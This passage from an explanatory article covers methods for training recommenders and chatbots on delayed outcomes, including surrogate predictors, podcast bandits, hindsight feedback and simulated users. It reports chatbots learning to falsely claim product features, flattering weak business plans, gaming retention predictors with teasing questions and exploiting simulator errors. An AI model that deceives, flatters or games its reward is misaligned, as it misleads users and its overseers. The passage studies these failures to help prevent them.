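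P(finish | book) = Σ P(finish | progress) × P(progress | book)

The sum runs over the possible levels of progress. The first factor takes 90 days to learn, but it is the same for all books, so the shop can learn it from old titles. The second factor differs from book to book, but the shop can update it every day. Suppose 10% of customers who barely start a book finish it, along with 40% of those who read a chapter and 80% of those who read a third. If 20% of a new book's first buyers barely start it, 30% read a chapter and 50% read a third, the shop can predict after one day that 54% will finish.

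Mann and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the extra error compared with the best possible predictor. Let D be the number of predictions the shop makes while it waits for one outcome, and N the number of books. Without the intermediate observation, worst-case regret grows with D × N, because the shop may have to make D uninformed predictions about each new book in turn. With it, leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most about:

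D × (outcomes) × (levels of progress) + N × (levels of progress)

The long wait now applies to each level of progress instead of each book. With 10,000 predictions per wait, 500 books, two outcomes and three levels, this comes to 61,500, compared with 10 million for the direct method. The advantage depends on new books arriving one after another. If customers ask about all the books in a steady random mixture, the waits overlap, and even the direct method's regret grows only with D + N.

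The split removes the noise of learning about each book separately, but it assumes that a book affects the outcome only through early progress. For example, it assumes that a customer who has read a third of a textbook is as likely to finish as one who has read a third of a thriller. If that is false, the prediction stays wrong for textbooks no matter how many people buy them. Mann and colleagues therefore add a correction for each item, which the system learns from the final outcomes as they arrive.

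They tested both versions on records of past behaviour. One task was to predict whether a software project on GitHub would receive at least three updates in three weeks, with the first week's updates as the intermediate observation. When the test switched from quiet projects to busy ones, both versions recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct method. On data from an online marketplace, both did better than the direct method when new items kept arriving. When the mix of items was stable, the version without the correction did worse than the direct method, and the corrected version did about as well. These tests measured prediction errors, so they don't show whether customers would have received better recommendations.

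### Podcasts that people return to

Spotify used a related idea to choose podcasts. Its older system recommended the show a user was most likely to play immediately. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, instead predict on how many days the user will come back to the show over the next 60 days. For a show the user has never heard, the score is approximately:

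chance of listening now × (1 + expected number of return days)

The shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. If a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would be expected to return on two days, the show scores 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, counting the first day. A history podcast with a 6% chance and seven expected return days scores 0.06 × (1 + 7) = 0.48, so the system recommends it even though the user is less likely to try it.

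The prediction counts only listening to the recommended show. One recommendation has a tiny effect on a person's total listening over two months, and Maystre and colleagues liken measuring that effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Ignoring everything else the person plays removes most of the noise. In offline experiments, their method needed as little as 1/120,000 of the data required by a more generic method.

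The method assumes that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to others. But a new favourite may replace an old one, and the score would still count all of the new listening as a gain. The method also assumes that people will listen to a show just as much in the long run whether they found it through a recommendation or through search. That lets Spotify learn from discoveries anywhere in the app, but people who search for a show may be keener on it.

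Live experiments addressed some of these doubts. Spotify selected podcasts for a group of users but didn't show them the recommendations. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected shows as users who saw them recommended, so most discoveries were due to the recommendations. In an A/B test against the older system, the new one increased listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days. In a larger test, total podcast listening also rose, so the new shows weren't just replacing other podcasts.

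### Updating the prediction day by day

The method still had to wait 60 days to learn whether people returned to a newly released show. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The system has to balance trying uncertain options against using the ones that look best so far. In a delayed-feedback bandit, it makes many more choices before it sees the result of each one.

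For each show, their system stores an estimate of its value and the uncertainty of that estimate. It uses these to draw a random plausible value for each show, then recommends the show with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, suits delayed feedback because it keeps trying different shows before results arrive. A rule without randomness could recommend the same show thousands of times before the first result arrived.

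The beliefs come from a Bayesian filter, a procedure that revises an estimate each time part of the data arrives. McDonald and colleagues record whether each listener returned on each of the 59 days after discovering a show. From older shows, they calculate the average pattern, how shows differ from it, and how much individual listeners vary. With only one early measurement, the update for a new show would be:

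estimate = average + [C / (B + W/n)] × (early result − early average)

C is the covariance across shows between the early result and the final one. B is the variance of the early result between shows, W is its variance between listeners, and n is the number of listeners. The full version does the same calculation with matrices that cover all 59 days.

Suppose shows average 3.6 return days in total and 1.0 in the first week, with C = 0.36, B = 0.09 and W = 1.44. A new show's first 16 listeners return on an average of 1.4 days in the first week. The multiplier is 0.36/(0.09 + 0.09) = 2, so the estimate rises from 3.6 to 4.4. If 1,600 listeners had the same average, the multiplier would be almost 4 and the estimate 5.2. The filter gives little weight to early results from a few people, which keeps the variance down.

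More listeners can't remove all the uncertainty. If the final totals of shows have a standard deviation of 1.5 days, the uncertainty after a week is 1.24 days with 16 listeners and 0.91 with 1,600. It can't fall below 0.90 with any number of listeners, because some shows start well and then lose their audience, and the only way to find out which ones is to wait longer.

In Spotify's data, most of the waiting turned out to be unnecessary. With enough listeners, the first eight days explained half of the variance in how many days people returned to different shows, and the first month explained 95%. The researchers learned the patterns from 200 shows and then simulated recommendations for 200 newer ones, using records of real listening. They compared four sources of feedback:

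- A system that waited for the full 60 days did badly throughout that time because it had nothing to learn from.
- A system that rewarded only a return on the second day did as well as the filter for about a month. It then stopped improving, because it had settled on a few shows that weren't the best.
- The filter kept improving.
- An imaginary system that saw all 60 days immediately did best, but the filter came close.

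In *Impatient Bandits*, an extended version of the paper, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) also tested a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest every day. Waiting for the full result was no better here than using the second day, because most of a show's time in the catalogue had passed before its first result arrived. The filter had less than half the regret of either. The researchers also prove a bound on regret that is tighter the more information early observations contain about the final reward. If early observations contain none, the bound becomes the usual one for delayed feedback.

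The filter's main assumption is that new shows develop as old ones did. When the researchers replaced the patterns from past shows with uninformative starting values, the filter did about as badly as waiting for the full reward. The past data therefore provided nearly all of the benefit, but they could mislead the system about an unusual show. For example, people might listen to every episode of a six-part series in its first week, and a filter trained on weekly shows would predict that they would keep coming back. Data from later days would correct the estimate, but only after the system had recommended the series too often.

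Spotify then used the filter to rank a shelf of unfamiliar podcasts in a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. Zhang and colleagues report large improvements, and Spotify adopted the method. The tested system didn't deliberately try shows it was uncertain about, so the result supports the filter but not the rest of the bandit algorithm.

Other algorithms for delayed feedback make different assumptions. Some estimate how long people will stay in total from how long each person has stayed so far. Another reweights an early yes-or-no signal to get an unbiased estimate of the later one, but Zhang and colleagues say this is hard to extend to dozens of continuous measurements. Others treat the short-term measures as perfect surrogates, so they don't have to wait for the long-term outcome, but they also don't correct their estimates later if the surrogates are wrong.

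### Discounts for newspaper subscribers

Yang and colleagues trained policies for deciding which *Boston Globe* subscribers should get a discount. Policies trained on predicted revenue performed about as well as those trained on actual revenue, but the comparison was imprecise. The experiment covered about 45,000 digital subscribers, 806 of whom received a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers predicted revenue with a surrogate index that combined six months of payments with the number of articles each person read in 20 sections of the website, and they judged the policies by actual revenue over 18 months.

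Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform giving nobody a discount. Discounts cost money immediately, while the benefit of keeping a subscriber builds up over time. Policies trained on an index did significantly better than no discounts if the index used at least two months of data. One month was too short because the discount was still running, so nobody had yet reacted to the return to full price. These results don't by themselves show that training on an index beats training on short-term revenue, because a policy that significantly beats the status quo and one that doesn't may not differ significantly from each other.

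The policy trained on the six-month index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the one trained on actual 18-month revenue, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $24 to a gain of $5. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so the estimate depended on the other 28%, and few people had received the discount. The result is therefore consistent with no loss from using predictions, and also with a loss large enough to matter to a newspaper. The comparison also leaves out the benefit of having a policy a year earlier.

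Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three years, but that figure comes from the index's own predictions, so any bias in the index would also bias the estimate.

### Looking for behaviours that precede more visits

The *Globe*'s index combined payments and reading into a single prediction of revenue. Google's researchers instead looked for a few behaviours to reward directly. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed two million infrequent users of a large recommendation platform. Only 2.3% had become frequent users five months later, and it is hard to train a model on such a rare signal.

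The researchers used behaviour in the first four weeks to predict who would be in that 2.3%. The model's AUC was 0.69, meaning it ranked a random user who became frequent above a random user who didn't 69% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Some of this accuracy came from how active users already were. Among users who had consumed similar numbers of items, the figure was only 57% to 63%.

The most consistent predictors were how soon people returned to the home page and how varied their topics were. As people became frequent users, they watched or read about more topics but also concentrated more on a few favourites, so one measure of variety rose while another fell.

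The researchers chose entropy, which rises when a person consumes more topics and divides their consumption more evenly among them. They multiplied the usual reward for an item by exp(5 × change in entropy), so an item that raised entropy by 0.02 received 11% more. In a separate experiment, an item received eleven times its usual reward if the user soon came back to the home page and found something else worthwhile. Both rewards reduce the variance because they come much sooner and more often than a change in visiting habits.

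However, a behaviour that precedes frequent visits doesn't necessarily cause them. The researchers looked for predictors that remained important across different samples of users, reasoning that these were more likely to be causal. This helps filter out chance correlations, but not confounding by something like free time, which would be present in every sample.

The live experiments are better evidence. Rewarding variety increased a proxy for long-term visiting, and the gain grew during the test. Rewarding returns to the home page increased visits mainly among infrequent users, the group where the researchers had found the pattern.

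### Deeper use at Pinterest

Pinterest has since applied a similar search to several parts of its product. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) studies people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it, and the researchers wanted to know what this group had done differently on the day itself.

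Clicks looked like a good sign when the researchers compared each user's activity counts with that user's own past. The researchers then accounted for how much people had seen by dividing each count by the number of images shown and subtracting the user's normal rate. With this change, clicks and brief looks at many categories became bad signs. Saving images and following one image to related ones were good signs under both methods. A company that used only the first method might have trained its system to encourage shallow browsing.

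Pinterest added three rewards to its home feed and tested them on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one meaningful action, such as a save, a search or a click.

| What the system learned to favour | Successful sessions | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Images that lead to downloads or screenshots later in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
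| Fewer images that people open and immediately abandon | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Images outside a user's established interests that the user still engages with | +0.1% | +0.15% |

These later actions happen within the same session, so they provide far more data than return visits. But the measures of success in the table are close to what Pinterest rewarded, so the number of weekly users is a more independent check. It rose by 0.1% in the home feed test that rewarded deeper sessions, and by a similar amount when Pinterest used the approach for notifications.

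The second reward failed at first. Pinterest counted an image as abandoned if the user closed it within one second and did nothing else with it. Average results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and returning less often. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. Short visits to an image meant different things for different people, so Wang and colleagues at Pinterest lowered the limit to half a second for less active users. In the next test, which lasted a month, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups.

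Pinterest also sets the weights on these rewards so that immediate engagement stays about the same. This constraint guards against a bad predictor, because the system can't give up much engagement today for a benefit that may never come. It would also rule out changes such as Facebook's reduction in notifications, which lowered use at first and increased it later.

### Choosing among policies with slow feedback

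Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, use fast feedback to train a family of policies and slow feedback to choose among them, instead of predicting the long-term outcome. In an example from their slides, they train one recommender with a weight of 0.8 on clicks and 0.2 on likes, and another with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A higher-level policy then learns from retention which recommender to use for each kind of user.

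Fast feedback teaches the system most of what it needs to know, such as which videos are about football and who likes them. Slow feedback only has to settle a few remaining questions. The theory behind this is a bound on the error in estimating a policy's long-term value from n long-term results:

error ≤ constant × √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / n)

P describes which policies seem plausible before any long-term results arrive, Q describes the best long-term policies, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If fast feedback brings P close to Q, the KL divergence between them is small and fewer long-term results are needed. In a numerical example, fast feedback had determined 49 of a policy's 50 parameters, which reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%.

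Since the choice depends on real long-term results, misleading clicks can't bias the comparison between policies. But this only helps if the family contains a good policy. If a company trains five chatbots on different mixtures of hearts and thumbs-ups, all five may praise weak business plans, and six months of retention data will only identify the least harmful one.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one, the higher-level policy chose how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness for different simulated people, such as a child or an expert, and another language model judged their satisfaction after five turns. This worked better than using the same balance for everyone. In another, based on data from a video service, the method got fewer clicks but had a higher return rate. The researchers gave the simulated users hidden long-term preferences that the higher-level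 policy could satisfy, so the tests show that the method can find such preferences but not how common they are among real users.

### Weighting the short term and the long term

All the methods so far treat short-term signals as a means to a long-term goal. Sometimes the short term also matters for its own sake. A job training programme may raise people's income in three years but lower it while they attend, and some of them can't afford that. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, therefore maximize a weighted sum:

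short-term value + λ × long-term value

A company can also maximize long-term value while requiring a minimum short-term value, which leads to the same kind of rule. If τₛ and τₗ are an action's short-term and long-term effects on a particular person, the best policy takes the action whenever τₛ + λτₗ is at least zero. The policy makes a recommendation that raises satisfaction today by 0.10 and lowers it later by 0.02 if λ is at most 5.

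This sum resembles Chou's blend of clicks and plays, but the weights have a different purpose. Chou's weights account for noise, so the weight on the proxy shrinks towards zero as the experiment grows. In the sum above, λ is how much the decision-maker values later benefits, and more data shouldn't change it. A company that cares only about the long term should give the short-term result no value of its own and use it only to improve the prediction.

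Early results can also help with missing data. People who are unhappy at first are more likely to leave a study, so satisfied people are overrepresented in the long-term results. Wu and colleagues correct for this by assuming that, among people with the same characteristics, treatment and early result, those who leave would have had the same long-term results as those who stay. The correction fails if people leave because of something the early measure doesn't capture, such as losing money after the last survey.

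### When the new policy makes the predictor wrong

A predictor learns from users who experienced the old policy. Training then changes the policy, which can change the relationship between early and late behaviour. At Spotify, a new listener might return to a podcast on five days partly because the home page keeps showing it. If a later version of the home page stopped showing it, discovering the podcast would be worth less than predicted. Maystre and colleagues estimate the value of a recommendation on the assumption that the rest of the system stays the same, so their estimates hold for one change at a time.

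A new policy can also change who shows a given behaviour. Yang and colleagues point out that perhaps only dedicated subscribers read certain sections of a newspaper. If an offer leads less dedicated subscribers to read the same sections, the index will overestimate how long these new readers will stay.

Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's users send at least five messages in their first week. Of these, 70% are still active after six months, compared with 40% of the others, so overall retention is 49%. A company trains the chatbot to maximize predicted retention, and it learns to end each answer with a teasing question. Now 60% of users send at least five messages, but nobody has become more likely to stay. Predicted retention rises to 58%, while actual retention stays at 49%.

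After six months, the company can refit the predictor. The group with five messages now includes many people who were only answering the teasing questions, so its retention is 55%. The new predictor gets overall retention right, but it still predicts higher retention for users who send five messages (55%) than for others (40%). Training on it would therefore continue to reward the teasing questions, although they don't affect retention. The company would need a randomized comparison of chatbots with and without the questions to show that they have no effect.

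Yang and colleagues kept some randomness in their policy for this reason. In a second experiment with 95,000 subscribers, they found some evidence that the relationship between subscribers' characteristics and revenue had changed, so they trained the next policy on the new data alone. Updates like this have to wait until the long-term outcome has been observed.

All of these predictors also need past cases with known outcomes. Spotify's records eventually show whether someone returned to a podcast, and the *Globe*'s show whether a subscriber kept paying. The chatbot company has no record that the dog-bowl business closed, so it can't learn from its data that early praise for such plans tends to lead to bad outcomes.

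## Feedback given after the outcome is known

A company can also ask users for their opinion later, once they know the outcome. If the woman with the dog bowls had rated the chatbot's advice after closing her business, she would probably have given it a thumbs-down. Her original thumbs-up was partly a forecast of how the business would do, and the chatbot had influenced that forecast.

### Foresight and hindsight

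*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight feedback, which depends on a prediction of how things will turn out, from hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing the result. Both reflect an expected utility, E[U(s, z)], where s is the state of the world, z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U measures how well things go, given what the user then does. The average is over the states the user believes possible for foresight feedback, and over the states in a separate model of the world, which the conversation doesn't affect, for hindsight feedback.

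Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it has 8K, so her foresight value for buying it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A chatbot then falsely assures her that it does, which raises her confidence to 95% and the foresight value to 0.9. The hindsight value of buying it is −1 whatever the chatbot claims.

### Training advisers with simulated hindsight

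Waiting for real outcomes is slow and exposes people to bad advice, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. They trained chatbots to help users choose a product in an online shop, a restaurant or an online course. Each case had three options, with a price and eight features per option. The chatbot could see all the listed details, while the user had one essential requirement and had to ask about it. The user's true utility was:

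- 0 for choosing nothing
- −1 for choosing an option that didn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, for choosing a suitable one

Two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbots. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,200 test cases. The researchers used both PPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs a reward model, and DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons.

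With immediate feedback, the judge compared the conversations before learning the outcome; with partial hindsight, it did so after learning whether the chosen option met the requirement. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
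| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while average true utility fell to −0.71, so users would have done better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of users made one. The chatbots had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With partial hindsight, utility rose instead. It stayed far below 1, although in some cases no option was suitable and the best possible score was 0. Full hindsight, which also revealed the facts about the other options, aligned satisfaction with utility.

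Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast in the restaurant and course tasks. Training on the shopping task also slightly changed its average accuracy on a public set of tests for false statements, from 44% to 50% with hindsight feedback and to 43% with immediate feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study that used the shopping data, compared a chatbot's claims with the answers it internally assigned the highest probability. It concludes that training on human feedback can make a model more likely to make statements without regard for their truth.

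### A test with real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

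| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, that rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

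The study covered only ten shopping scenarios and took about five minutes. Participants didn't spend their own money, and the outcome appeared on the screen moments after the decision. The experiment shows the value of knowing the outcome but not the problems of waiting for it, such as users forgetting details or becoming hard to reach.

### How much hindsight is enough

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. Suppose an evaluator compares two outcomes after N steps, and the first is better by D in total discounted reward. The probability of preferring the first then lies between:

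σ(β(D − ε)) and σ(β(D + ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in value into a probability, and β describes how consistently the evaluator picks the better outcome. The theorem requires that both outcomes start from the same situation, that each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that γ is below 1. It also assumes the evaluator's choices follow σ, so larger differences in value produce more reliable choices.

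The error term ε is the largest difference that rewards after the cut-off could make, as in the earlier bound for short horizons. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, ε is still 16 after 180 days. With six months of hindsight, the evaluator is therefore guaranteed to usually prefer the better outcome only when the two outcomes differ by more than 16, out of a possible total of 100. The bound does not account for faulty memory or inaccurate simulation.

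### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead. The simulator doesn't base the outcome on the chatbot's claims, so falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution doesn't give the television 8K resolution in the simulation. In one test, Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training. True utility with PPO still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the model ten times its size simulated them.

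This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the chatbot can still influence what the user does, and the simulator may overrate some actions. Training then favours replies that lead users to those actions, and misleading replies may do that most easily. For example, launching the dog-bowl business might have a true value of −0.5, compared with 0 for staying in the job. A simulator trained on too many success stories might assign the launch a value of 0.2. False praise would then earn a higher reward than honest doubts, even with hindsight.

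*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking and the exploitation of a simulator's errors as the same mathematical problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that when simulated users gave highly predictable replies, an agent kept earning high rewards in training while its real competence fell. More varied replies prevented this, but variety wouldn't help if every reply contained the same error.

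Another weakness of partial hindsight is that the evaluator never learns about the options the user didn't choose. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended a $950 model and said it was the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain, but the true utility was 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1.

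### Rewards from simulated conversations

A simulation can also cover the rest of a conversation, as in *CollabLLM*. A language model with a hidden goal plays the user for up to w turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average over these continuations of:

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final result with a known solution or document, a second term penalizes long conversations, and a language model judges interactivity. A window of w = 2 gave a good balance between better results and the amount of computation.

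In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured a reply that wrongly guessed what the user wanted. The conversation-level reward favoured a clarifying question, because the user's answer led to working code.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. In simulated conversations, one version raised the share of coding tests passed from 11% to 13% and accuracy on hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time.

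The training also made the model ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

These gains depend on how realistic the simulated user is. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants against different simulators and tested them with 283 people. Training against a model told to play a user raised an assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. This rose to 58.1% when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. Larger simulators produced better assistants only when they were trained on real messages.

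The simulator in *CollabLLM* was also a role-playing model, yet its assistant did better with real people. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't contradict each other directly. *CollabLLM* compared the result with a known solution, which may also have given its assistant less opportunity to exploit the simulated user.

Simulated users are also too lenient. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave ratings that were too high. After an agent's error, they tended to change course quietly where people would push back. If all ratings were too high by the same amount, the excess would cancel out in training, but a simulator that tolerates errors penalizes them too little. Even a perfect simulation of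 a user's reactions wouldn't show whether the result was good for the user, a limit that *MIMESIS* (2026) acknowledges, particularly for tasks where the agent has to persuade someone.

### Asking real users later

Follow-up surveys can record what happened after a conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about a hobby. About 95% answered a survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75% reported following the advice. Right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

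A company couldn't simply use such answers as a reward. People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies. Those who followed the advice may have already been more motivated, or may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them. Rewarding advice that people followed and felt good about could therefore encourage flattery.

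More specific questions can show the difference between two systems more clearly. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a chatbot session with a survey-only version. A week later, 56% of those who replied in the chatbot group reported a sudden insight, against 23% in the survey-only group. These two conditions differ much more than two versions of the same chatbot would.

High reply rates take effort and money. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and asked whether they regretted what they had disclosed. Participants received up to three reminders per session and earned $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus, or about $47 each at the average session length, excluding the initial survey. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 chatbot users completed a paid follow-up.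 A quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots, so a survey inside an app would have missed them.

Missing survey replies can make the worse of two chatbots look better. Suppose 30% of people who get advice from a frank chatbot end up with a bad result, compared with 40% of those who use a flattering one. People with good results answer the survey 6% of the time. People with bad results answer 2% of the time if the advice was frank but only 1% if it was flattering, because more of the flattered users have left in anger. Bad results then make up 12.5% of the replies about the frank chatbot and 10% of those about the flattering one.

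Late answers also depend on memory. Someone whose business failed may remember the chatbot's advice as more reckless than it was. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck. Privacy is another obstacle, because the company has to keep a person linked to a conversation for months, then ask about matters such as debt or illness. People who delete their chats drop out of the data, and they may be the ones with the most sensitive problems. A small random sample of well-paid participants could still be enough to check a simulator or a learned value predictor, even if it were too small to train on directly.

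### Checking whether work lasted

For code, a company can check the result without asking anyone, and Cursor expects longer agent tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback. One possible check is whether the code survives. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that survival depends heavily on how researchers define it, although it seems like an objective measure of quality. The study followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects for at least five months and compared AI agents' code with human code in 88 analyses.

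Code from agents that worked under human supervision lasted at least as long as human code in almost every analysis. The results for Devin, an agent that works autonomously, depended on whether the researchers treated each line as independent. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in the same project, only three did, no more than expected by chance. A reward that counts each line separately would have the same problem, because a thousand surviving lines from one project may provide little more information than a single decision to leave them alone.

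Changing code doesn't always mean it was bad. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Sawada and colleagues, who found that developers most often changed AI-written files to add features and human-written files to fix bugs. A reward for code survival would penalize both kinds of change unless it distinguished between them. It also needs a rule for weighting contributions of different sizes. *Will It Survive?* (2026) weights them equally, since otherwise a few very large ones could dominate the result.

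### Crediting one answer among many

Even an accurate late outcome may be little help in judging a particular answer. Suppose half of users report a good result, and better advice on a decision raises that share by 10 percentage points among those who asked for it. A survey about that decision needs about 390 replies per version of the advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company instead asks about general satisfaction, and the better advice raises the share of satisfied users by only 0.1 percentage points, it needs about 3.9 million replies per version.

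Researchers can reduce this problem in simulations by replaying the same situation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains agents to run a simulated business. During training, it restores the business to its state on one morning and runs four continuations with the same history and the same future random events. Differences in the results then come from the agent's decisions. A company can't do this with real users, because each user experiences the consequences of only one answer.

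Once a task has ended, *RELACE* (2026) adds the recorded final result to the model's context and compares the probability the model assigns to each of its earlier actions with and without that result. Kleine Buening and colleagues make a similar comparison using the user's next message, so their hindsight comes only one turn later. Both methods rely on the model's estimate of how an action relates to what followed, which may be wrong when results depend on events that were not recorded.

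No published system appears to have trained a chatbot on what happened to its users weeks after a conversation. *LARC* (2026) comes close in one respect, because its model makes a prediction about each automated software job when the job starts and learns from the real result only after it finishes. The researchers replayed past records from two software projects, NumPy and pandas, in chronological order instead of using a live system, and the model learned to make predictions rather than to advise anyone. They warn that results from a narrow or delayed part of the work can influence predictions about very different jobs. A chatbot that learned from its users' business ventures would face a similar problem, because the first results would come mostly from businesses that failed quickly.

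## Whether the long-term measure is the right goal

A company that could record what happened to its users months later would still have to choose which outcome to train on. Most would choose retention, because they already record it and their income depends on it. But people can keep using a product that does them little good, so retention is also only a proxy for how much the product helps them. Rewarding a system over months creates another danger, because the system can earn more reward by changing what its users want.

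### Using a product more than one wants to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The paper's mathematical model shows how a platform can make the same mistake even if it only wants its users to be happy.

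In the model, a user sees one item after another, and two sides of her decide whether to go on. After each item, there is a probability p that her impulsive side wants another, in which case she continues automatically. Otherwise her reflective side decides, and the model treats its preferences as what she really wants. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side until it has had enough. The chance that it is still interested after an item is q, and spending the same time elsewhere is worth W. The expected number of items per visit, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are:

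T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted to see, and the second covers those she sees only because she can't stop. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and she stays away if S would be negative.

Suppose that v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so she wants to see ten items on average.

| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
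|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.84 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform kept making its content harder to stop watching, visits would get longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, visits are longest at the value of p that leaves her with no net benefit. The platform can't detect this from the length of visits, because an average of 13 items could also result from keeping p at 0 and raising q to 0.923 with content that holds her interest for longer. Her benefit would then be 6.5 instead of 2.

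Content that is hard to stop watching can also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, as in v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the benefit grows from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Over that whole range, visits keep getting longer, from 10 items to almost 19.

Retention is a better guide than visit length in this model, because the user's reflective side decides whether to return. But a return visit shows only that S is positive. She comes back whether a visit is worth 5 or 0.1, so a company can take away nearly all the benefit without losing her. Real people also open apps out of habit, which this model doesn't include.

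Another problem with the formula is that benefit depends on W, the value of doing something else, which a product could lower. For instance, a user might neglect her friends until they stop calling. At p = 0.75, reducing W from 1 to 0.8 raises S from 2 to 4.6. This gives her more reason to return, even though the product is no better and the rest of her life is worse.

### Flattery and the wish to return

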